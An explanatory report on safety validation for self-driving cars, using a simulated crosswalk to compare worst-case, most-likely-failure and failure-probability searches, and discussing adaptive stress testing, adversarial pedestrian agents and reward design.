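# Severity and Probability in the Search for Dangerous Scenarios

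## The crosswalk example and the meaning of severity, probability and risk

Safety validation means checking, usually before release, that a machine will operate safely in its intended surroundings. Much of it consists of running the machine, or a simulation of it, through many situations and noting which ones end badly. A tester can sometimes try every situation with a simple machine, but a self-driving car meets too many combinations of roads, weather and people for that. The tester therefore has to decide what to look for, and in particular how much weight to give to the harm an accident would do and how much to how likely it is.

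The most severe accident and the most probable one are often different. The most severe may require a coincidence so unlikely that nobody will ever see it, while the most probable may happen every week and only scratch the paint. The accident that kills the most people over a year may be neither of these.

### A car, a pedestrian and a tester

A car approaching a crosswalk is a convenient example because researchers have already simulated one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a car moving at 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second) along an otherwise empty two-lane street, with one or two pedestrians about to cross. In the simplest layout, a single pedestrian starts two metres short of the middle of the near lane and walks at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane in about 1.4 seconds, and the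 car covers 16 metres in that time. In a second layout, the pedestrian starts four metres away, so the car covers 32 metres. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) assumes a comfortable braking rate of 2 metres per second squared for similar driving software. At that rate, the car needs about 31 metres to stop. A gentle stop is therefore just possible in the second layout, if the car reacts at once, and impossible in the first.

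The driving software is the system under test, the one whose safety the tester examines. In Koren and colleagues' version, it treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a slow vehicle ahead and keeps its distance. It ignores anyone who is not yet in the road, so it may fail to avoid people who move quickly off the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this design is not safe; they wanted to show that their method could find the weakness.

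A scenario is a specified course of events in which the system interacts with its surroundings. Here, each scenario is one approach to the crosswalk. A disturbance is anything the tester varies to provoke a failure. At each time step, Koren and colleagues' tester sets six numbers for every pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration (along the road and across it) and four for errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The search can therefore find collisions caused by a pedestrian's sudden movement, a bad sensor reading, or both. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of such methods, also counts weather as a possible disturbance.

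The tester can make the pedestrian do anything, but people do some things more often than others. The tester therefore needs a behaviour model, which is a probability distribution over what the people in a scenario might do. Koren and colleagues use a bell curve centred on zero acceleration, so a pedestrian holds course on average and a violent swerve counts as improbable.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a left-turn scenario from Corso and Kochenderfer. The disturbances come from an oncoming car, and time runs in steps of 0.18 seconds. At each step, the car behaves normally with probability 0.976, makes a given moderate change of speed with probability 0.01, and makes a given large one with probability 0.001. The steps are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Over ten steps, the probability of one hard slowdown at a particular step and normal behaviour at the other nine is about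 0.0008. For three hard slowdowns at particular steps and normal behaviour at the other seven, it is less than one in a billion. These are behavioural probabilities, which measure how likely the people or agents in a scenario are to act as the scenario requires.

### What the word "risk" covers

Severity is how much harm a scenario causes if it occurs. It can be measured in deaths, injuries or money, and in the crosswalk example it is the pedestrian's chance of dying.

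The usual definition of risk in engineering is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft safety standards. "Combination" does not have to mean multiplication, so many of the conflicting views that came later are compatible with this definition.

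The guide also breaks the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the crosswalk, exposure is how often the car approaches a crossing with somebody near the kerb. The hazardous event is that the person steps out in front of it. Avoidance includes both the car's braking and the pedestrian's jump backwards. Behavioural probability is therefore only one factor in the probability of harm. Pedestrians quite ordinarily walk steadily into the road, but a death occurs only if the car also responds badly.

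Many technical fields go further than Guide 51 and multiply probability by severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common technical meanings of the word, including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and the expected value of the harm, which is probability times severity. This expected-value meaning entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. Recent work on driving also uses it. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) computes the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision times its estimated harm, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) equates risk with expected collision severity. This report uses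 "expected harm" for that quantity and "risk" for the broader idea in Guide 51.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) make the broader idea precise in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. Removing the probabilities leaves the pairs (s, x), which Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard. Their example is the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but a great risk to someone in a rowing boat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. A list of terrible accidents with no probabilities attached is therefore a list of hazards.

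### Three search tasks

Answering Kaplan and Garrick's first question requires finding the scenarios, which is a technical problem in itself for complicated systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this problem into three tasks. Here, d denotes a complete course of disturbances, such as everything the pedestrian and the sensors do during one approach, and p(d) denotes its likelihood under the behaviour model.

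Falsification looks for any d that makes the system fail. It gets its name because a single failure refutes the claim that the system is safe. The search does not use the likelihood p(d), so a one-in-a-trillion leap counts as much as a common stumble. This is a reasonable way to find unsuspected faults.

Most-likely-failure search looks for the course of disturbance with the greatest p(d) among all those that end in failure. It is used because some failures will always remain possible in a setting like road traffic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that validation therefore has to determine which failures are most likely, as well as whether one can occur.

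Failure probability estimation gives the probability that a single approach ends in failure, rather than an example of a failure. The probability is the sum of p(d) over every d that ends in failure. Corso and colleagues say the main use of this method is certification, because a regulator can compare the probability with a limit.

None of these definitions includes severity. Under each one, a failure either happens or does not, so if "failure" means any contact between car and pedestrian, a fatal impact counts the same as a brushed sleeve. A tester can account for severity by defining failure more narrowly, for example as a collision above a certain speed, or by including severity in a weighted score. The tester can also run a worst-case search in the full sense, looking for the most harmful scenario regardless of how likely it is.

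### Four scenarios

The following table gives invented figures for four ways an approach to the crosswalk might go wrong.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Probability per approach | Chance of death if it occurs | Occurrences per billion approaches | Expected deaths per billion approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian walks steadily off the kerb and the car brakes late | 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
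| B: pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van | 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| C: pedestrian waits, then leaps in front at the last moment | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| D: pedestrian brushes the side of an almost stopped car | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last column is probability times severity times a billion. For A that is 10⁻⁷ × 0.05 × 10⁹, or 5.

A worst-case search returns C, since half of those leaps are fatal. But C occurs only once in a trillion approaches. A most-likely-failure search returns D, which happens ten times as often as A and a million times as often as C. Scenario A has the largest expected harm, although C is deadlier and D is more common.

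Estimating the failure probability does not identify A either. The four probabilities add up to about 1.11 × 10⁻⁶, or 1,110 failures per billion approaches, and D accounts for 1,000 of them. Eliminating D would cut the failure probability by 90 per cent, which would look excellent in a safety case, but expected deaths would fall only from 7.1 to 7.0. Eliminating A would cut the failure probability by only 9 per cent, but expected deaths would fall by 70 per cent.

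The ranking also depends on how finely one divides the scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick note that each entry in such a list is a category. Their "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. D likewise covers contact with the mirror, the door and the wing, at various walking speeds. If one divides D into twenty equally likely versions, each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and A becomes the most likely failure even though nothing in the world has changed. The total expected harm stays the same, as long as the categories do not overlap.

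Severity and frequency can also diverge in measured results. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines a type of driving model that works from both images and language. For seven classes of driving scene, it separately reports how much disturbance the model tolerated before its path error exceeded a 15 per cent budget and how severe its failures were. The model tolerated more disturbance in scenes with stop signals and intersections than in lane-keeping. Yet 11.8 per cent of its failures at stop signals and 8.8 per cent at intersections fell into the two highest severity bands, against 2.9 per cent in lane-keeping. A single score would have hidden this difference. Tolerance is only a rough stand-in for probability, though, because it doesn't measure how often a disturbance of that strength occurs on the road.

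### What a single number leaves out

A ranks first by expected harm, and for many purposes that is enough to decide which scenario to work on. But Kaplan and Garrick object to calling the product of probability and consequence "risk". They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent mishap can have the same product. For example, an accident ten times rarer than A and ten times as deadly would also produce five expected deaths per billion approaches, and someone might have good reasons to care which of the two they faced.

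Their alternative to the product is a risk curve, which orders the scenarios by severity and gives, for each level, the probability of an outcome at least that bad. For the crosswalk, 1,110 approaches per billion end in a scenario with a chance of death of 0.0001 or more, 110 in one with a chance of 0.05 or more, about 10 in one with a chance of 0.2 or more, and 0.001 in one with a chance of 0.5. Scenario C is visible at the far end of the curve but not in the total of 7.1 expected deaths. Quantitative risk analysts still work this way. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes risk through the probability distribution of outcomes and cites Kaplan and Garrick for computing both components.

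Any such list can be criticized as incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were less worried by the accidents it listed than by those it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept this criticism and add a row, "other", for everything not yet on the list. They would estimate its frequency as they would for any other row, starting from the fact that no such accident has happened yet, since one that had would already have its own row. This works better for probability than for severity, because a long record without a fifth kind of crosswalk accident is evidence that such accidents are rare, but not of how deadly one would be.

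Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief based on the available evidence. After a few billion approaches, a fleet operator would have something close to a frequency for D. Nobody will ever observe a frequency for C, which should occur once in a trillion approaches, so its probability of 10⁻¹² can only come from a behaviour model and is only as accurate as that model. An error in the estimate matters less for C than for B, because C would need ten thousand times its stated probability to match A's risk, while B would need only two and a half times.

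## Searching for the worst case and what it returns

A worst-case search does not use probabilities, so the tester does not have to estimate one as small as 10⁻¹². The tester needs only a simulator, a set of disturbances to vary and a score for how badly each run went.

### How the search runs

At the crosswalk, the tester's program first chooses a series of disturbances, such as the pedestrian's acceleration at every time step. The simulator runs the approach, and the program scores the result, often by the miss distance, which is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian at any moment. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at once and the car stops six metres short. The program then delays the step by half a second, and the gap falls to four metres. Because the gap shrank, the program tries a longer delay, and it continues until the gap reaches zero or the computing budget runs out. Purely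 random trials, which don't use near misses to guide the search, would also find a collision eventually, but Corso and colleagues warn that they can be hopelessly slow when failures are rare.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, ran a simple search of this kind at a zebra crossing. They varied only how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian appeared, from 6 to 18. The score was the time gap between the car and the pedestrian passing the point where their paths crossed. For each of 100 simulated pedestrians, who differed in perception, decision-making and movement, the program tried 15 random timings and fitted a statistical model to predict the score at untried ones. It then repeatedly used the model to pick a timing, simulated it and updated the model, for up to 60 iterations.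 For eight pedestrians, the worst timing left a gap of less than 1.5 seconds, which Wang and colleagues count as unsafe. A search like this always returns a worst case, even if it is harmless, and for some slow and cautious walkers the worst timing still left about four seconds.

Miss distance works for a simple requirement like "do not hit anyone". For more complicated requirements, testers often write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. They then score each run by its "robustness", the margin by which it keeps the rule. For example, a car might be required never to be within 1 metre of a pedestrian while moving faster than 2 metres per second. If d is the gap and v the speed, the margin at each moment is the larger of d − 1 and 2 − v, and the score for the run is the smallest margin at any moment. A negative score means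 the car broke the rule.

With this kind of score, a gap of 0.4 metres gives a margin of −0.6 whether the car is moving at 5 metres per second or 15, so the search gains nothing by making the car go faster. The formula also compares metres with metres per second, and Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate the result. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester must know their ranges. The score can also switch abruptly from depending on one variable to depending on another, which makes it harder to optimize.

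### Scoring by harm

Neither score measures harm. Miss distance is zero for every collision, so a search guided by it ranks a fast impact no higher than a slow one. *Evaluation of Pedestrian Safety in a High-Fidelity Simulation Environment Framework* (2022) makes a similar criticism of the collision rate, calling it intuitive but one-sided.

A tester who wants the most harmful scenario can replace the score with the estimated probability of a serious injury. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that puts realistic pedestrian movements into the driving simulator CARLA, calculates this probability as P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)), where v is the impact speed in metres per second. P is about 7 per cent at 2 metres per second and about 51 per cent at the example car's full speed of 11.17. The formula gives 4 per cent even at zero speed, so a tester should apply it only to runs in which the car hits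 someone.

*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of score directly. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The simulated car travelled at 7 metres per second and braked only for a pedestrian who was in the road and less than ten metres away. At the stated braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.8 metres to stop, so it can just stop for someone already in the road when it comes within ten metres, but not for someone who waits on the kerb until it is closer.

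One version of the pedestrian earned a fixed 3,000 points for any collision. It learned to stay on the pavement until the car was close. The other version earned points in proportion to the change in the pedestrian's momentum, a rough measure of injury. It also waited, but in the last few time steps it turned to meet the car head-on. Its average change in momentum was 474 kilogram-metres per second, compared with 286 for the first version. A third pedestrian, which followed a simple formula of attractions and did no learning, averaged 376, so its collisions were more severe than those of the version trained with the fixed reward.

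The harm score therefore led to worse accidents. But the car had the same braking rule in both cases, and both trained pedestrians exploited the same weakness in it. The second pedestrian also changed direction, which made the impact worse but revealed no further fault in the car.

### The suicidal pedestrian

The best-known work of this kind is *Suicidal Pedestrian* (Yang, 2023), which is meant to produce dangerous encounters that could lead to severe accidents but may be missing from recorded driving data and scripted simulations. The pedestrian is again a reinforcement learning agent, this time in CARLA. One of its two alternative reward functions rewards any collision with the car, and the other rewards a collision at high speed, so the study covers both falsification and a search for harm.

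Earlier methods often fixed where the pedestrian started and restricted its movements. Yang lets the pedestrian move freely and places it and the car anywhere on the map, which makes the scenarios more varied than a single crosswalk could. The starting distance between the two is limited, according to Yang's master's thesis at Aalto University, also called *Suicidal Pedestrian*.

Yang tested two driving programs that had learned to drive from sensor data by imitating expert drivers, and reports that the pedestrian effectively exposed their decision errors. HIIT, a Finnish research institute for information technology, presents the work as a way to generate test scenarios automatically. Neither claim depends on real pedestrians behaving like this one. But it is hard to tell decision errors apart from collisions that no driver could have prevented, since a pedestrian that tries to get hit will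 cause both.

Priisalu, Paduraru and Sminchisescu (2023), in *Varied Realistic Autonomous Vehicle Collision Scenario Generation*, object that it is unlikely that all the pedestrians in a real scene would behave abnormally. In their method, pedestrians try to reach a destination, and the program searches for starting positions that lead to collisions.

### Why the result can mislead

Lee and colleagues urge caution for a more general reason, because in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure. Their example is an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. No driving software can rule out a collision in this case, because the outcome depends on someone else's steering. If a tester may choose any movement for the other road users, a thorough search will nearly always end in a collision, and testers learn little about the system from that result. They therefore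 often restrict the search to plausible movements or exclude collisions that are the other party's fault.

Some of these collisions are unavoidable. Suppose the pedestrian leaps out when the example car is five metres away. Even if the car braked instantly at 8 metres per second squared, a hard emergency stop, it would still hit the pedestrian at 6.7 metres per second. A pass-or-fail test records a failure for a perfect car and a terrible one alike, so it gives the engineers nothing to fix. A harm score does a little better, since *HABIT*'s formula gives the perfect car a 22 per cent chance of causing a serious injury, against 51 per cent for a car that never brakes.

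The search can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problem. If they eliminated only scenario C, the last-moment leap, they would prevent just 0.0005 of the 7.1 expected deaths per billion approaches, and they might make the car worse at ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues tuned the distance at which a simulated car starts an emergency stop, once against the eight risky but plausible encounters from their search and once against an exaggerated jaywalker who dashes, freezes and doubles back. They then tested both settings on the same 100 human-like encounters. The car tuned against the jaywalker lost an average of 0.25 seconds per encounter and braked abruptly in 38 per cent of them, compared with 0.05 seconds and 17 per cent for the car tuned against the plausible encounters.

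The comparison somewhat favours the plausible pedestrians, because the final test used the same behaviour model that generated the eight encounters. The jaywalker also followed fixed rules at random timings and did not come from a worst-case search, though such a search tends to produce pedestrians like it. The extra caution did not increase the minimum margin, which was 1.62 seconds, against 1.80 for the other car.

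The worst case can also fail to distinguish a good car from a bad one, since both may hit a pedestrian who leaps out at the last moment. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (Huang and Kurniawati, 2021) proposes measuring how far a pedestrian must depart from a safe path to get hit. The method generates safe paths across the road, finds for each one a "kamikaze" path that stays as close as possible to it but ends in a collision, and averages the distance between the two paths in each pair. A larger average means the car leaves more room for error.

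They also prove that if the distance has mean δ and variance V, the probability that a safe path and its colliding counterpart are within a small distance η of each other is at most (V + 2ηδ) / (V + δ²). With V at 0.01 square metres and η at 0.1 metres, the bound is about 21 per cent for a car with a mean distance of one metre and 10 per cent for a car with two. In their simulations the measure rose as the collision rate fell. The probability in the bound refers to the paths the program generates, not to how often real pedestrians take them.

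### What a found failure is good for

The best argument for worst-case search is that a failure is conclusive, and anyone with the simulator can replay it to check. If a developer believes that the car always stops for a visible pedestrian, a single run in which it doesn't stop disproves that belief, however improbable the run is.

This proves only that the failure exists in the simulator. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), researchers recreated a generated scenario on a closed road, with a pedestrian suddenly emerging from behind an obstruction. The real vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs, even though the researchers had limited its speed. This is good evidence that the weakness is real, but not that pedestrians often expose it.

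The search also works without a behaviour model. Early in development, or in a new city, testers may not have reliable figures for how often people run into the road, and a wrong figure could lead them to dismiss a real danger. If someone might cause the scenario deliberately, its ordinary frequency matters even less.

Finally, an unlikely scenario may expose a defect that likelier ones share. A pedestrian leaping from the kerb would reveal that the crosswalk software ignores anyone not yet in the road, a defect that would also appear when someone walks off the kerb at a normal pace. If the same defect is why the car brakes late in scenario A, a repair prompted by scenario C could prevent up to five expected deaths per billion approaches, ten thousand times C's own contribution. The engineers get this benefit only if they find and fix the cause of the failure, rather than just teaching the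 car to recognize leaps.

Wang and colleagues' results give some support to searching for hard cases, provided that the pedestrians are plausible. When they tuned the car on randomly chosen encounters, its smallest margin on the final test was 1.23 seconds, still below their safety threshold. Tuning on the encounters from the search raised that margin to 1.80 seconds.

### Signs that a search has gone wrong

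The simplest check is to replay the failure with a car that brakes as hard as physically possible the moment the pedestrian moves. If that car also crashes, the scenario cannot show that the software made an avoidable mistake. The tester can also replay it with an older version of the software. If every version fails in the same way, the cause is probably the pedestrian's behavior. Lee and colleagues build this comparison into the search, looking for scenarios in which the system under test fails but a baseline does not.

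Another warning sign is a score that keeps getting worse while the car does the same thing in every run. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the momentum rose because the pedestrian turned towards the car. A tester who looked only at the score might have reported this as a more serious defect in the car.

Some failures are caused by the simulator rather than the car. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded journeys. Simulated pedestrians can be unrealistic too. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, CARLA's built-in pedestrian, which heads for its destination with only basic avoidance, had several collisions at the zebra crossing, while their human-like pedestrian had none in 20 runs at each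 of four timings. When a failure disappears with a more realistic pedestrian, testers need to look for causes other than the car's design before anyone changes it.

A problem may also appear only after engineers fix a worst case. *HABIT* measures the share of a car's braking events that occur when no pedestrian is crossing. If this share rises sharply after the fix, the engineers have probably tuned the car for a pedestrian it will never encounter.

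A search that finds no failures is also suspect, because, as Lee and colleagues note, falsification generally cannot prove that failures are absent. The score may be guiding the search poorly, or the budget may be too small. A tester can check for these problems by planting a fault, such as making the car ignore pedestrians who approach from the left, and running the search again. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find faults in the original car is very weak evidence that the car is safe.

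## Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, so unlike a worst-case search it needs a behaviour model. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have since applied it to cars, flight-planning software and ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to steer several simulated vessels towards one that carries collision-avoidance software, with a reward that discourages abrupt turns.

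### The aircraft study

ACAS X monitors the airspace around an aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. In about 75 million simulated encounters, it cut the probability of a near mid-air collision from about 4.4 in 10,000 to 3.6 in 10,000. An encounter counted as a near mid-air collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes to find out how the remaining cases happen.

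Their simulator advances one second at a time, for up to 50 steps. While no alert is active, the testing program chooses how each pilot changes speed, turns, climbs or descends. A behaviour model built from radar records of American airspace gives the likelihood of each choice. The simulated pilots always obey an alert's instruction to climb or descend, but only after a delay of five seconds for the first alert and three seconds for later ones.

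Each choice affects what the aircraft and the software do next, so the search is a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning is designed for such problems. Lee and colleagues give the program a fixed reward if the flight ends in a near-collision. If it does not, they subtract the smallest distance between the aircraft during the flight. At each step before the end, the program's reward is the logarithm of the likelihood of the choice it made.

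The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a whole flight is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. In the left-turn example from Corso and Kochenderfer, a normal step has probability 0.976 and scores −0.024, while a hard slowdown has probability 0.001 and scores −6.9. Ten steps with one hard slowdown therefore total −7.1, and ten steps with three total −20.9, so the more likely sequence has the higher total. If the reward for failing is sufficiently higher than the reward for not failing, the program with the highest total has found the most likely failure.

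The prototype came as a compiled file whose internal state the testers could not see. The program therefore chose random seeds instead of movements. A seed is a number that sets a random-number generator, and the same series of seeds always reproduces the same flight. The program stored the seeds it had tried as branches of a tree and, at each branching point, followed the one with the largest value of

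Q + c√(log N / n)

where Q is the average score after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the program has tried that seed there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds the program has rarely tried, so it does not settle too early on the first promising branch. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the other aircraft was already above when the pilot obeyed the order to climb. In several others, a pilot first steered against the alert, which Lee and colleagues regard as very rare in practice. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

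Near-collisions occurred in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some of them showed a definite fault in which all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two systems by searching for encounters in which one failed and the other did not. Using 2,700 starting encounters for each search, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. These results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which the American standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

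Likelihood mattered to the designers because every precaution had a drawback. ACAS X could guard against a sudden climb by alerting earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how often pilots make such climbs.

### The reward at the crosswalk

Koren and colleagues adapted the method to the crosswalk. Their reward has three parts:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian;
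- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out without a collision;
- −log(1 + M) for every other time step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one relative to the normal variation. When the quantities vary independently, as they do here, M = √((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)² + …), where each a is a departure from the expected value and each σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. If the pedestrian holds course and the sensor makes no error, M = 0 and the step carries no penalty. A departure of one standard deviation in a single quantity carries a penalty of 0.69, and a departure of ten carries a penalty of 2.4. The penalty for finding no collision is so large that almost any collision scores better than none.

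This step penalty follows the likelihood only roughly. Under a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood falls by M²/2. Suppose one pedestrian makes a single movement of ten standard deviations and another makes ten movements of one standard deviation each. Under the bell curve, their total penalties are 50 and 5, so the second pedestrian is far more likely. Under the crosswalk reward, the penalties are 2.4 and 6.9, so the first pedestrian scores better. The search can therefore rank one extreme movement above a series of small ones that the behaviour model rates as much more likely.

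*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) later changed the step penalty to M itself, which makes the two pedestrians tie at 10. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability, which would rank them correctly.

### Three layouts and two solvers

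The first two layouts were described earlier. The third is the first layout with a second pedestrian, who starts five metres beyond the middle of the lane and walks the opposite way.

Koren and colleagues ran both the tree search from the aircraft study and a deep reinforcement learning solver on each layout. In the second solver, a neural network receives the positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car and outputs the next disturbance. After each batch of simulated steps, the solver adjusts the network towards choices that led to better scores. The table gives the number of simulator steps each solver used and the score of the best collision it found. Scores closer to zero are better.

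| Layout | Tree search: simulator calls | Tree search: score | Tree search: score with sensor noise removed | Learning solver: simulator calls | Learning solver: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| 2: one pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3: two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

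The learning solver found the better-scoring collision in every layout. Much of its advantage came from sensor noise. The tree search used a random seed to set all the disturbances at once, so it could not reduce the noise exactly to zero, and small errors added up over a long run. With the noise removed, the gap in layout 1 shrank from 69 points to 9. In layout 3, the single seed also tied the two pedestrians' movements together, so the tree search could not easily move one without moving the other.

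The difference in computation is less certain. Koren and colleagues say the learning solver needed less than 1 per cent of the tree search's calls, which is true for layouts 1 and 3, but in layout 2 it needed 43 per cent. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in its results. A single tree search in layout 2 needed about 18,500 calls on average to find its first collision, whereas the learning solver's figures count the calls until it settled on a solution.

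### Why the likelier collision was the more useful one

A pedestrian would score −1.7 by departing from expected behaviour by one standard deviation two or three times in the whole approach. The pedestrian in layout 2 therefore did almost nothing unusual, so the starting position or the car must have caused the collision.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a version of the crosswalk problem in which the car starts 35 metres from the crossing. At its usual speed, it would reach it in 3.1 seconds. The pedestrian in layout 2 reaches the middle of the lane in 2.9 seconds, so they collide unless the car slows down. The car has room for a gentle stop, but it brakes too late because it does not respond to people who are not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest correcting this defect by having the car monitor the area beyond the kerb.

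With the same timing, the pedestrian in layout 1 would be more than two metres past the middle of the lane when the car arrived. To be hit, this pedestrian has to slow down or turn towards the car. The tree search produced a pedestrian who almost stopped and then turned sharply into the car, and the learning solver produced one who followed a smoother curve. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both collisions, and for those in layout 3, and say these cases give the designer no insight into how to improve the car.

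When ordinary behaviour leads to a collision, there is a good chance that the software is at fault. It isn't always, because ordinary behaviour can cause a collision that no car could prevent, such as when a pedestrian walks into a car that has already stopped.

The scores also do not show that accidents like the one in layout 2 are common on the road. The step cost measures how unusual the pedestrian's actions are from a given starting position, but not how often people start there. That depends on exposure, which the tester has to measure separately.

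### Searches that stop too early

Three layouts cover very little of what a car might encounter. Koren and Kochenderfer let the starting positions and speeds vary continuously and trained one network on the whole range. For example, the car could start about 26 to 44 metres away, and the pedestrian could stand still or walk at up to 2 metres per second. They also divided the range into 32 regions and ran older solvers at the centre of each.

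The single network found a collision somewhere in each of the 32 regions, and its best score was −91.67. The best score by any solver at a centre point was −98.85, so the most likely collision lay between grid points. A finer grid would soon require a lot of computation, since dividing each of the five starting variables into three would already take 243 separate searches.

Rewarding likely behaviour can also prevent a solver from finding any failure. A pedestrian who never does anything unusual receives the smallest penalty at each step, so a solver may learn to repeat such behaviour and never reach a collision. The crosswalk reward counters this with a large penalty for runs that end without a collision and a distance term that favours pedestrians who end up closer to the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried an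 algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance. It found crosswalk failures without the distance term, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

### Twenty-five versions of one accident

Even a search that works well may keep finding the same failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated one car following another towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. They counted a failure whenever the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the rear car. They set a tree search to find 25 failures.

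A pedestrian caused all 25 failures. The front car typically stopped well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. The ordinary reward is zero for every failure, with no bonus for a new kind, so once the search finds an easy failure, small variations on it score almost as well.

Corso and colleagues therefore added a reward for dissimilar failures. To measure how far apart two paths are, they divide each path into the same number of segments and average the distances between the centres of matching segments. The reward grows with the distance between a new failure's path and the paths of the failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures now consisted of 19 collisions between a car and a pedestrian, 4 caused by the car and 15 by the pedestrian, and 6 collisions between the two cars. In the 4 caused by the car, the front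 car did not brake enough for someone on the crossing. In the 6 between the cars, the second car followed too closely.

Those ten failures are a clear improvement over none because they point to possible faults in the driving software. But the new reward measures only differences between paths, and failures with different paths can have the same cause, which may be why the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) reports the same lack of variety at a crosswalk and a similar improvement after changing the reward.

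### Rewarding the car's mistakes

In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues redefined failure using part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. When a collision occurs, the rules assign responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous.

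The rules define danger by minimum distances. For a car travelling at speed v towards something stationary, the safe distance along the road is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration the rules allow during that time, and b is the braking they then require. Corso and colleagues set a to 0.1 g and b to 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. They set ρ to zero because their simulated car reacted without delay. The example car, at 11.17 metres per second, then has a safe distance of 9.1 metres. With a response time of half a second, the distance would be 15.6 metres. The choice of values therefore affects which collisions count as the car's fault, and they warn that industrial users should choose them with care.

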